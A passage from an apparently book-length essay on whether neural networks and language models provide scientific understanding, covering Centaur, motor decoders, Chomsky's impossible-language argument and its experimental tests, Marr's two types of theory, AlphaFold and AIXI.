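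Other tests suggest that Centaur doesn't do these tasks the way people do. Bowers and others reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some experiments with misleading ones, such as to always answer with the letter J. In some cases Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the psychologists' models did, so it can't have been relying on understanding the task.

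*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues more generally that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mental mechanism and the same method could model almost any data with statistical regularities. This is Green's old worry that a network can fit anything. The criticism of the method is fair, but a model that predicts the choices of new people has still captured some regularity in how people choose, which researchers could try to identify.

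*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) says that Centaur's makers assume functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. A stronger criticism is that matching behaviour isn't enough even for a functionalist, because functionalists also care about how mental states cause one another. If Centaur makes the same choices as people but through a different process, most functionalists would deny that it has a human mind.

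In the *Nature* version, Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a model that still has to be turned into a theory, and they give an example of how that might work. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts, some more reliable than others. A language model suggested from the data that people choose the product with more good ratings and use the best expert to break ties. A simple model of this strategy predicted less well than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the simple model had missed, and found that people had followed the best expert against the majority. They changed the simple model to weigh both considerations together, and it then predicted about as well as Centaur. The explanation of people's choices is this revised model, which a person can state in a sentence, and the researchers used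 Centaur to find what the first version had left unexplained.

### Whether accuracy costs understanding

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks that cases like this will be hard to find where the brain's own computations are complicated. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2020), she argues that the most accurate models of neurons now give scientists the least understanding. Her main example is decoding movement from the motor cortex so that a paralysed person can control a cursor or a robotic arm.

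The decoder that researchers used for nearly three decades assumes that each neuron has a favourite direction and fires most when the person intends to move that way. It estimates the intended movement by adding up the favourite directions, weighted by how fast each neuron is firing. If a neuron whose favourite direction is down fires 30 times a second and one whose favourite direction is left fires 10 times, it estimates a movement about 18 degrees left of straight down. Some of the decoder's assumptions are false, such as that the favourite directions are evenly spread. But it is easy to see that if the second neuron fires faster, the estimate turns further left. In 2006 researchers added a Kalman filter, which smooths the movement and is still fairly easy to follow. Later, a trained network outperformed the filter, but nobody could say in advance how its answer would change if one neuron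 fired faster.

Chirimuuta takes this ability as her test of understanding. The test comes from physics, where Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman held that you understand a theory if you can tell roughly what follows from it without doing the full calculation. She expects networks will always do worse on this test than simple models, because even if someone extracted the equation a network computes, it would be nonlinear and have too many terms for anyone to see what it implied. Her argument covers only networks used as mathematical tools for finding what neurons compute, not every network meant to resemble the brain's structure.

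Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that she has confused understanding a model with using it to understand the world. They imagine a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding up the first two, and understands his model perfectly. Alice has a better model, which multiplies each factor by a different number and adds the results, but she often mixes up the multipliers and always forgets the fifth factor. Suppose the true multipliers are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the third factor is 20 and the others are 10. The right answer is 34. Bob predicts 20. Alice predicts 35, even if she swaps the second and third multipliers. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better than Bob, although she understands her model less well than he understands his.

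Crook and Kästner are right that a model can be hard to understand and still teach us more than an easy one. But Alice knows that there are five factors and roughly what each contributes, while users of the movement decoder don't have this knowledge. The example shows that partly understanding a good model can be worth more than fully understanding a bad one, but it doesn't show how anyone could come to partly understand a network. Crook and Kästner would use methods for interpreting networks and combine the results with what neuroscientists learn in other ways. Whether this works will vary from case to case, so Chirimuuta is too confident that the trade-off is permanent.

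She also assumes that a model predicts neurons more accurately because it is closer to what the neurons compute. Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin tested a similar assumption in 2020 on artificial data produced by a process they knew. Nautilus reports that some of the models that predicted best were the furthest from the true process and had features it lacked. In such a case there is no trade-off between accuracy and understanding, because even someone who understood the accurate model completely would still be wrong about the process.

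### What else a scientist has to know

Emily Sullivan, another philosopher, thinks that opacity is the wrong thing to worry about. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that what usually prevents understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to explain. She compares three medical or biological networks that she considers equally opaque:

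| What the network does | Evidence for the link | What we can learn, according to Sullivan |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles | Strong, since doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer | Why some moles need a biopsy |
| Predicts diseases from medical records | Partial, since the network sometimes tracks doctors' decisions to order tests | How such prediction is possible, and which patterns to investigate |
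| Guesses sexual orientation from faces | Very weak, since it picks up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs | Almost nothing about the origins of sexual orientation |

Given five photographs of each man in a pair, the third network correctly identified which of the two was gay in 91% of pairs. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones in the womb. Sullivan's comparison shows why the network's accuracy did not justify that conclusion.

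Opacity and link uncertainty are harder to separate than Sullivan suggests. In 2018 some of the researchers behind the skin cancer network reported that a network of this kind was more likely to classify a mole as cancerous if there was a ruler in the photograph, because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. Our knowledge of moles and cancer supports the network's conclusions only if they are based on the mole. Sullivan does require some high-level knowledge of what a network responds to, and accepts methods that highlight the important parts of a picture. But that means understanding at least a little about how the network works. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, also questions her account, and compares these networks to phenomenological models, which describe how things behave without explaining why.

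In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart sets out the conditions under which a network that predicts an event would enable a scientist to understand why it happened. The network would have to contain an explanation, such as a law or a mechanism, that is at least roughly correct. The scientist would have to accept the explanation, have good reason to do so, and be able to reason with it, for example about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances.

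A meteorologist whose network correctly predicts a thunderstorm usually meets none of the last three conditions, because she doesn't know what the explanation is or whether there is one. She could run the network again with different temperatures to learn what else it would have predicted, but not why. Beisbart accepts that she could meet the conditions if she knew enough about the network, and that networks can help in other ways, such as by suggesting causes to investigate.

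His best example comes from astronomy. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the movements of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravity from it. But they had built the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies, and had assumed Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes another network that, without such help, learned to predict orbits but did not find the laws behind them. It compares neuroscience to astronomy during the thousand years when astronomers predicted the planets' movements with circles upon circles.

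Neuroscience might be a special case, because what it tries to explain is itself a network. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) discusses Gualtiero Piccinini's suggestion that a brain has a capacity because of the strengths of its connections, so a set of weights could explain the capacity. In one sense this must be right, but a list of weights has the same drawback as the list of gates for Carlini's calculator. The weights of a vision network are also not the connection strengths of any brain.

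### Asking why a brain has some feature

Some questions about the brain don't require us to know how a network works inside. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson distinguishes explaining how the parts of a system produce what it does from explaining how the system came to be that way. Neuroscientists mostly want to know about the parts, while machine learning researchers usually talk about architectures, objectives and learning rules, which explain how a network came to be the way it is. She thinks much of the confusion over networks in neuroscience comes from this difference. She also warns that "explained" variance in statistics means only variance that can be predicted. Entrants in a contest called "Explaining the Human Visual Brain", for example, competed to predict brain activity.

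Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs argued in 2023 that networks are especially useful for asking why brains have the features they do. If a feature appears in networks whenever they are trained on a certain task, and not otherwise, the brain may have that feature because it too was shaped by the task. The training could stand in for evolution, learning during a person's life, or both.

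Their best example is face recognition. People find faces much harder to recognise upside down, and the effect is larger than for most other objects. Many psychologists took this as a sign that the brain has special machinery for faces. Dobs, Kanwisher and colleagues trained one network to recognise individual faces and another to recognise kinds of object. Only the network trained on faces had the same trouble with upside-down faces that people have.

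The network trained on objects had seen fewer faces, which could have explained this result. So they trained another network on as many faces as the face-recognition network had seen, but only to detect faces, not to tell them apart. It did not show the effect. Then they trained a network to distinguish car models, and it had trouble with upside-down cars. A network trained on upside-down faces had trouble with upright ones. The effect therefore seems to come from learning to tell apart many similar things that are nearly always the same way up, and a brain wouldn't need any machinery specific to faces to show it.

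The argument is still an inference from networks to brains. It assumes that learning to recognise faces tends to make many kinds of learner worse at upside-down faces, which researchers can test by changing the architecture, the learning rule and the starting weights. It doesn't assume that brains and networks use the same algorithm. The grid-cell results show how skipping such tests can mislead researchers, and why they also need to check that the feature wasn't already implicit in the network's training targets. The ringed place cells used as targets came close to specifying a grid, whereas the face network wasn't trained to be bad at upside-down faces.

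Researchers also need independent evidence that the brain faced the same task as the network. People learn to tell faces apart, but it is much less clear that human vision developed to sort photographs into a thousand categories, which is what most vision networks learn to do.

The absence of a feature can also be informative. The networks in Malhotra's experiment learned to classify objects but did not become sensitive to the relations between parts, even when those relations were the only clue. So learning to classify objects probably isn't enough to explain why people have this sensitivity. It may come from some other task, such as picking things up or putting them together, or from something in the brain's design that these networks lack. Researchers could test these explanations by training networks on those tasks or building in that design.

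## Whether language models amount to a theory of language

The linguist Noam Chomsky's best-known objection to language models is also that they lack something, in this case a limit on what they can learn. Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025) summarises his complaint as being that they "learn too well". This objection is more specific than Green's worry that a network can fit anything, and researchers can test it, because it identifies what a good model of human language should have difficulty learning.

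### All and only the possible languages

Chomsky wants to explain the capacity that lets a child learn whatever language the people around her speak. In 1965 he set a standard, explanatory adequacy, for theories of this capacity. Besides saying which English sentences are grammatical, a theory should allow for every language that people could acquire, and for no others.

A language could form negatives by putting "not" after the third word of every sentence. The rule is simple, but linguists know of no language that works this way. Real languages have rules about phrases. In "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the verb agrees with "key" although "cabinets" is closer. Chomsky proposed that children are born with a universal grammar, which restricts the rules they consider. This would account both for what languages have in common and for how children learn them from so little evidence.

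His argument against language models is roughly this:

1. A theory of the human language capacity must distinguish the languages people can acquire from those they can't.
2. Language models learn both kinds equally well.
3. Therefore language models are not such a theory, and their success with English doesn't explain how people learn it.

*The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a 2023 newspaper essay by Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, describes programs like ChatGPT as "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If that is true, it is reasonable to conclude that language models do not amount to a theory of language, because we can learn little about human language from a model that learns impossible languages just as well.

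### Accuracy and insight

Chomsky had made a broader complaint at an MIT symposium in 2011, saying that researchers who used statistics had a new notion of success, "approximating unanalyzed data". The computer scientist Peter Norvig replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that accurate description has always been a large part of science. He considers engineering success evidence, though not proof, that a model is scientifically correct.

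One of Norvig's examples is the spelling rule "I before E except after C". In a trillion words of text, "I before E" alone gives the right order about 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because of words such as "science" and "ancient". Norvig says that more detailed statistics would be far more accurate but would give no concise insight into spelling. That insight would require a model that included sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from.

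Another of his examples supports Chomsky. If n judges all shake hands with one another, there are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. For a court of up to nine judges, a table of the answers is as accurate as the formula. If a tenth judge joins, the formula still gives the answer, 45, but the table has no entry for ten judges.

Language models can deal with new sentences, unlike the table. In 1957 Chomsky argued that a statistical model would have to treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse as equally improbable, since nobody had ever used either. Norvig trained a crude model on books from before 1955, and it gave the first sentence about 10,000 times the probability of the second. This refutes Chomsky's claim about statistics, but it doesn't explain why some conceivable languages don't exist.

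### The claim that models refute innate grammar

Steven Piantadosi went much further than Norvig, and regards the architectures of language models as our best theories of language. He wrote in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, released in 2023, that the models' success "undermines virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". He argues that they come to represent both syntax and meaning, although nobody builds a grammar into them. He still held in the version published in 2024 that they implement genuine theories of language.

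Language models have learned a lot of grammar, but the probabilities they assign to sentences don't measure it directly. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, point out that OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the second sentence has rarer words. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ only in the relevant word, such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is". In one set of such tests, GPT-2 preferred the right verb every time for plural subjects and 79% of the time for singular ones. People get about 85% right on the same task.

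In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) replied to Piantadosi that children become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than the models read. They also doubted that studying an artificial system reveals much about a natural one, just as studying jet engines reveals little about birds. They argued that a theory has to offer an explanation people can interpret, and pointed out that we need a theory of what people know about language before we can judge whether a model knows it too. The test sentences about keys and cabinets support this last point, because they depend on the linguists' concept of a subject.

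McCloskey's distinction between a network and a theory also applies to language models. GPT-2's weights are not a claim about language, but the proposal that people learn language as GPT-2 does would be a theory. It would imply, for instance, that whatever is hard for people to learn should also be hard for GPT-2.

### Scrambled English

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the second premise of Chomsky's argument. They noted that Chomsky and his allies had cited only one experiment for it. In that experiment, Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers (2020) found that an older type of network could learn which verbs go with which subjects even in unnatural versions of English.

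Kallini and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on ordinary English and on altered versions of the same text, with five training runs for each. The table applies their main alterations to a made-up sentence. (They actually rearranged tokens, which are sometimes only parts of words.)

| Alteration | Example | Difficulty for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | She feeds the very old cat at noon today | Easiest |
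| A new random order for every sentence | noon very She today the cat feeds at old | Hardest |
| One fixed order for all sentences of the same length | old She noon the today cat feeds at very | Next hardest |
| The same reordering within each group of three | the She feeds cat very old today at noon | Fairly close to English |
| Every other word, then the rest | She the old at today feeds very cat noon | Fairly close to English |
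| Whole sentence reversed | today noon at cat old very the feeds She | Close to English |
| Verb ending moved four words later | She feed the very old cat S at noon today | Almost the same as English |

They measured difficulty by perplexity. If a model gives the next token probability p, its surprisal is −log₂ p, and perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/32 would have an average surprisal of 5 and a perplexity of 32, as if it were always choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. The unaltered text, or a control very similar to it, had the lowest perplexity in every group.

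We learn least about GPT-2 from the result for random order, because random shuffling destroys information. Nine different words can appear in 362,880 orders, so even a perfect predictor could have up to log₂ 362,880, or about 18.5, extra bits of surprisal on a nine-word sentence. This is about 2 bits per word, enough to quadruple the perplexity. The other alterations are reversible, so a perfect predictor would do as well on them as on English, and any extra difficulty must come from the way GPT-2 learns.

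The rules that move verb endings come closest to those that linguists call impossible, because placing the endings requires counting. GPT-2's perplexity hardly changed, so Kallini and colleagues also measured the surprisal of the endings. Surprisal was lowest when the endings came straight after the verb. The models trained on the counting rules also learned to predict the endings in the right places, but less well.

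The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that this experiment does not compare impossible languages with languages whose rules depend on phrases. The criticism is fair because a learner can find the position right after the verb by counting zero words, so the experiment compares a short count with a longer one.

### Opposite results in other languages

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 models on 12 languages and on scrambled versions of each. They used translations of the same sentences so that every model read the same content. In 11 of the languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than all its scrambled versions at every stage they measured. In Italian, swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens lowered the perplexity very slightly, but the difference could have been due to chance.

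Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tried six alterations in each of nine languages and reached the opposite conclusion. The real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance. It was easier than its fully reversed version in only two of the nine languages, whereas Yang and colleagues had found reversed text harder in all twelve languages they tested.

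Ziv and colleagues suggest that training settings, the amount of text or the choice of tokens might explain the conflict, but they think a sound method should not depend so heavily on such choices. They treated whole words as tokens, while the other two teams used tokens that could be parts of words. Rearranging those tokens can break words up, which would make the altered text harder for a model for reasons unrelated to grammar. On the other hand, counting wins treats a tiny difference like a large one. Ziv and colleagues also report about 81 hours of computing for 81 datasets, at an hour per model, which implies that they trained only one model on each. Someone needs to repeat both experiments, changing one setting at a time.

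A more recent experiment doesn't resolve the conflict. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 reached a loss of 0.83 on English, 1.81 on reversed English, and 1.63 on English with a negation rule that depended on whether the word count was odd or even. The differences are large, but each loss comes from a single run, and Kallini and colleagues had found reversed English only slightly harder to learn.

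Comparisons between languages are even less favourable to GPT-2 as a model of how children learn language. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-2 had higher perplexity on real Russian, Turkish and Arabic than on English shuffled in groups of three. Children learn all four real languages at roughly similar ages, and no child learns shuffled English. So either perplexity is a poor measure of how learnable a language is, or GPT-2 learns very differently from a child.

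### What the difficult languages have in common

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that models have trouble only with languages that are random or unusually complicated. A language with a different fixed order for every sentence length amounts to many scrambled languages at once, which any learner should find harder. They say that learning several other impossible languages almost as easily as English counts against the models.

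Futrell and Mahowald, who worked with Kallini on the original experiment, reply that all the impossible versions in it were harder to learn than English. They also think the pattern of difficulty matters more than whether a model passes or fails. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) takes a similar approach. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that Kallini and colleagues had no principled way to rank languages by how impossible they are.

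The pattern does suggest that GPT-2 learns relations between nearby words most easily. Related words tend to be close together, as they are in the texts that Cagnetta and colleagues measured, and Futrell and Mahowald call this tendency information locality. Shuffling within groups of ten tokens separates related words more than shuffling within groups of three, and the resulting text is harder for GPT-2 to learn. Reversing a sentence leaves every word with the same neighbours, and it makes little difference to how easily GPT-2 learns.

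Chomsky's premise is false as a claim about all impossible languages, since GPT-2 has real difficulty with some reversible scrambles. But it is close to true for reversal and counting rules. A preference for relations between nearby words is much weaker than a universal grammar, and it doesn't explain why no known language has rules that count words.

There is also surprisingly little evidence for the other premise, that there are languages people can't learn. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers some real rules of Italian and some invented ones, such as putting the negative after the third word of a sentence. According to Futrell and Mahowald, the volunteers learned the invented rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones. Brain scans showed different activity for the two kinds of rule, so the volunteers may have learned the invented ones as puzzles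 rather than as language. But the volunteers were adults, and it would be unethical to raise a child in an impossible language to test whether children can learn one.

Chomsky can still point out that no known language has such rules. But Ziv and colleagues, who are sympathetic to his view, accept that history and the needs of communication also affect which languages exist. A counting rule might be learnable and still die out because it is awkward to use in conversation.

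### The words a child hears

Yang and colleagues trained each model on about 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years of life. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or perhaps 11 trillion words. Even a child who heard 10 million words every two years would need more than two million years to hear that many.

A model trained on far more words than a child hears can't show that the child could learn the same grammar from what she hears. This is the strongest part of Kodner and colleagues' reply to Piantadosi. Models trained on less text are more relevant, and they do better than the difference in training data might suggest. Yang and colleagues trained models on only 10 million words and found exactly the same order of difficulty among the scrambled versions of English as Kallini and colleagues had found with more text.

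Since 2023 a competition called the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear by early adolescence. The best entries in the first year scored higher on the competition's tests, many of which covered grammar, than some models trained on trillions of words. But those entries went through the same text hundreds of times, and the organisers concluded that models still fell short of people on many tests.

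Chomsky's followers think an innate grammar would let models learn from as little language as children do. Futrell and Mahowald reply that networks with built-in grammatical structure have needed somewhat less text than other networks, but still far more than children. Bowers and Mitchell argue instead that the gap is what one would expect of systems without human biases. Neither side has produced a system that learns as much as a child from what a child hears.

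The number of words may also be a misleading measure. A child who hears "cup" can often see the cup, reach for it and be understood, while GPT-2 gets only the word. A child might learn some things by looking that a model has to learn from extra text. Researchers could test this by giving models pictures or conversation along with the same number of words.

### What linguists can use models for

Models are most useful to linguists as proofs that something is learnable. If a linguist says that no learner could acquire a rule without innate grammar, one model that acquires it refutes the claim. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text in which the subject always stood next to its verb. The text included no sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", but the models still favored verbs that agreed with the subject over verbs that agreed with the nearest noun.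 In a similar test, an earlier type of network had learned a rule based on word order instead, so the result depends on the network and its training.

Such a proof shows only what is possible. Futrell and Mahowald say that linguists used to think a learner had to be restricted to a narrow set of rules, since otherwise it would memorise examples or generalise wrongly. Networks can represent an enormous range of rules and still often generalise well, because training biases them towards some rules without excluding the rest. Universal grammar is therefore no longer the only apparent explanation of how language could be learned, though children may still have one.

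Models can also serve as baselines. People read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict, and language models estimate predictability much better than psychologists could before. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers slow down at "fell" because they have taken "raced" to be the main verb. They slow down more than the word's unpredictability alone would explain. A theory of reading therefore has to explain the extra delay, which psychologists could not have measured without a good estimate of the delay caused by unpredictability.

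Futrell and Mahowald take a position between Chomsky's and Piantadosi's. They don't consider language models a complete theory of language, and say that nobody has one. They think linguists still have the best account of what people know about grammar. They would keep concepts such as "subject" even if a network turned out to handle subjects in a very messy way. Similarly, someone with the full list of gates in Carlini's calculator would still need the concept of addition to understand what it does.

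Some critics of Futrell and Mahowald doubt that this is a middle position, because the two also think the success of models favours theories in which people learn language from patterns of use and its categories have no sharp boundaries. That success shows that such theories can work, which many linguists had doubted, but it is weaker evidence that they are true of people.

Information locality is a better example of how a model might contribute to a theory. It is a claim about languages and learners that people can state without mentioning any network's weights. It helps explain why English speakers say "big brown box" and not "brown big box", since boxes are often brown and so "brown" and "box" help predict each other. It also suggests that people should find reversed English much easier to learn than English shuffled in groups of ten, which researchers could test on volunteers.

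## Whether there is a short theory to find

Chomsky's search for a universal grammar assumes that grammar has a compact theory. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that it might not, because the rules of English syntax might be useful conventions for turning thoughts into a string of words, "rather than deep principles about the nature of intelligence". If intelligence as a whole is like that, there may be no short theory to find, either before or after people build intelligent systems.

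### Marr's two types of theory

Some problems have what Marr called a Type 1 theory, which explains what a system computes and why (the top level in his framework). Such a theory has to be found only once, and engineers can then look for better algorithms without changing it. Other problems have only a Type 2 theory, in which many processes solve the problem together and their interaction "is its own simplest description".

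His example was protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids folds into a particular shape. Many forces act on the chain as it moves. Only a few matter at any moment, but those few are decisive. If most of the forces matter at some stage, a theory that leaves some out will go wrong. In 1977 the most promising researchers simulated the forces in detail to see what shape the chain settled into.

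Marr saw a spectrum between the two types, and he found untidy cases in his own field. Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two visual textures apart only if the textures differ in certain simple statistics, such as how often two points a given distance apart are equally bright. The theory was elegant and usually right, but Julesz himself found textures that differ in these statistics and still look the same to people. Marr replaced the theory with a messy collection of processes for grouping edges and blobs. He warned that a clean theory can predict very well and still be wrong about what is going on.

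It is also hard to tell which type a problem is. Finding a short theory settles the question, but failing to find one doesn't show that there is none. A large program that works may depend on one crucial idea hidden among hundreds of minor decisions. Marr judged the large programs of his time harshly, because the only possible virtue of a Type 2 theory is that it works, and most of them worked badly. Trained networks work well, so they pass his test for a Type 2 theory, but he would still have wanted to know whether they contained a shorter one.

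### Protein folding after AlphaFold

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes. In a contest to predict shapes that researchers had measured but not yet published, about two thirds of its predictions were roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements.

The network had learned from about 170,000 known structures, and it also used the sequences of related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other, so pairs that change together across species are likely to be neighbours. This pattern is very useful for predicting structure, but it isn't a theory of folding, because a real chain folds without using the sequences of related proteins.

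Researchers therefore learned to predict protein shapes accurately without a simple theory of how proteins fold, much as Marr might have expected. But there was already a short principle about the result of folding. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen had argued that a protein normally settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, roughly the most stable one available to it. This principle explains why a chain ends up in its final shape, but nobody can find that shape by checking every possibility, because a chain of a few hundred amino acids has far too many.

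AlphaFold may have learned something like this principle. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave it candidate shapes for proteins without the sequences of related proteins, and its confidence was a good guide to which shapes were correct. They concluded that it had learned an approximate energy function. In the same year Carlos Outeiral and colleagues found that the intermediate shapes produced by several prediction programs did not match experiments on how proteins fold. Such programs can therefore predict a protein's final shape without showing how it folds.

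Intelligence could be like protein folding, which has a short theory of the outcome but no known short way to get from a protein's sequence to its shape.

### The case for irreducible detail

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers had repeatedly made the mistake of building their own understanding of chess, speech or vision into their programs. This helped for a while, until others with more computing power overtook them using search and learning, general methods that need little knowledge of the subject. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity.

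The history is mostly as Sutton describes it, but it shows which programs perform best, not whether a short theory exists. A hand-written theory of vision might perform worse than a network because the theory is incomplete, and a complete one might still be too slow to use. Sutton's conclusion also allows for a short theory of search and learning.

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, similarly argue that brains, like trained networks, adjust a vast number of connections until they fit the world, without finding the rules behind it. They call this "direct fit" and compare it to evolution.

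Hasson and colleagues illustrate this with a network of about 180,600 weights, which they trained on 10,000 points between −5 and 5 from a sine wave, a curve that repeats for ever. The network predicted new points in that range almost perfectly but failed badly outside it, although anyone who had recognised the curve could have continued it. They then trained the same network on 30,000 points between −15 and 15 from a randomly generated curve. The network did well even though there was no simple rule to find. They think real life is more like the random curve, and that a brain with enough experience rarely has to go beyond the range it knows. The 200 million photographs used to train one face-recognition network, for example, include so many kinds of face that almost any new face resembles some of them.

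The sine wave example shows that a network can succeed without finding a rule, even when a very short one exists. Studying a successful network may therefore not reveal a theory, but that doesn't mean there is no theory to find. "Within the range it knows" is also less clear for photographs than for points on a line. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun pointed out that new photographs almost never lie between the training examples in the strict geometrical sense. A new face has to resemble the old ones in some looser way, and a theory would have to explain how the network learned which resemblances matter. It is even harder to see how a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could lie between earlier proofs.

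In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggest that we can give a compact account of how a network learns but not of what it has learned. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They expect the same of brains, so they advise neuroscientists to look for the rules of development and learning instead of trying to describe everything that adult neurons do.

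This is plausible, but a short description is not always an explanation. AlphaZero's training code is a short description of its weights, because running it again with the same random numbers would in principle reproduce them exactly. Yet the code doesn't explain AlphaZero's moves. A description may also be long for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A language model's weights have to store the capital of Mongolia and the plot of *Hamlet*, which a theory of intelligence wouldn't need to include. So intelligence might have a short description even if the weights don't.

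### Whether intelligence is beyond explanation

Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence can be understood. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online resource for their book, they point out that people have often wrongly declared things inexplicable. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. Biologists have since explained a great deal about life without such a principle.

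This is a good answer to people who find intelligence mystical, but it doesn't answer Marr. Protein folding isn't considered mystical, and a process can obey ordinary physics and be open to study without having a short theory. Biology is also a mixed precedent, because natural selection is a very short theory but explaining how a liver works takes many books.

Their argument from regularity is better. People could guess that fire had an explanation because it burned in many places in much the same way. Intelligence is regular too, since people used brains that evolved when our ancestors were making handaxes to invent nuclear reactors. Bees, by contrast, can build hives but not dams. If people had needed a separate part of the brain for each invention, we would have less reason to expect general principles.

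A brain that can do all this must have something general about it, but that might be mainly the ability to learn, together with a culture that accumulates what people have learned. We would then be left with Lillicrap and Kording's compromise. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* comes close to accepting it for language models. It grants that a short, complete description of ChatGPT may not exist, because the machinery behind a single behaviour could occur in a thousand places. It compares this to the way chemists understand fire, even though nobody may ever predict where each ember from a burning log flies.

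### A definition of ideal intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that part of the theory already exists, including a precise account of why we should prefer simple hypotheses. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter used this account in 2000 to define an ideal agent called AIXI.

AIXI repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It rules out the programs that disagree with anything it has seen so far and gives each of the others a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. It then looks for the best plan, meaning a rule that says what to do next after anything it might observe. The value of a plan π is

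V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) R(q, π),

where the sum covers every remaining program q, and R(q, π) is the total reward the plan would earn, up to some fixed time, if q described the world correctly. AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest value, and repeats the calculation after the next observation.

Suppose pressing a button has produced a reward ten times in a row. A 20-bit program represents a world where the button always gives a reward, and a 30-bit program represents a world where it gives ten rewards and then stops. Both fit everything AIXI has seen, but the shorter program gets about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as much weight. If these were the only programs left, AIXI would press the button again.

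Ray Solomonoff, who invented this weighting in the 1960s, showed that it leads to accurate predictions in any world that a computer could simulate. Suppose the world produces an endless series of ones and zeros, and we add up the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of a one. The expected total is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected total can't exceed about 350 however long the series continues, so large errors must become very rare.

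This is a short general theory that explains why one method can succeed in many different worlds, and how learning about a world fits with choosing what to do in it. But nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can work out in general which programs will eventually produce an output and which will run for ever. Even a version restricted to programs of 100 bits would have to consider about 10³⁰ of them.

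The choice of programming language matters too. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that in a badly chosen language, the most heavily weighted program could describe a world where departing from a fixed routine leads to disaster. AIXI would then follow the routine and never discover its mistake. The definition therefore works well only if we choose sensibly which worlds count as simple. It also treats the agent as separate from its world and sets no limit on its computation, whereas brains and computers are part of the world and have limited time and energy.

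Marr wrote that exhaustive search could in principle solve chess, but that the real interest lay in the pieces of computation that people apply to the game. AIXI relates to intelligence in much the same way that exhaustive search relates to chess. It defines a goal but explains almost nothing about how a person or a network with limited time comes close to it, and nobody knows whether there is a short theory of how they do.

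### Whether networks come to resemble one another

According to the universality hypothesis, networks with different designs and training come to work alike. If they do, that would be some evidence of a short theory. Simon and colleagues argue that behaviour shared by many systems should depend mainly on what the systems have in common, and so should be simpler to describe than any one of them.

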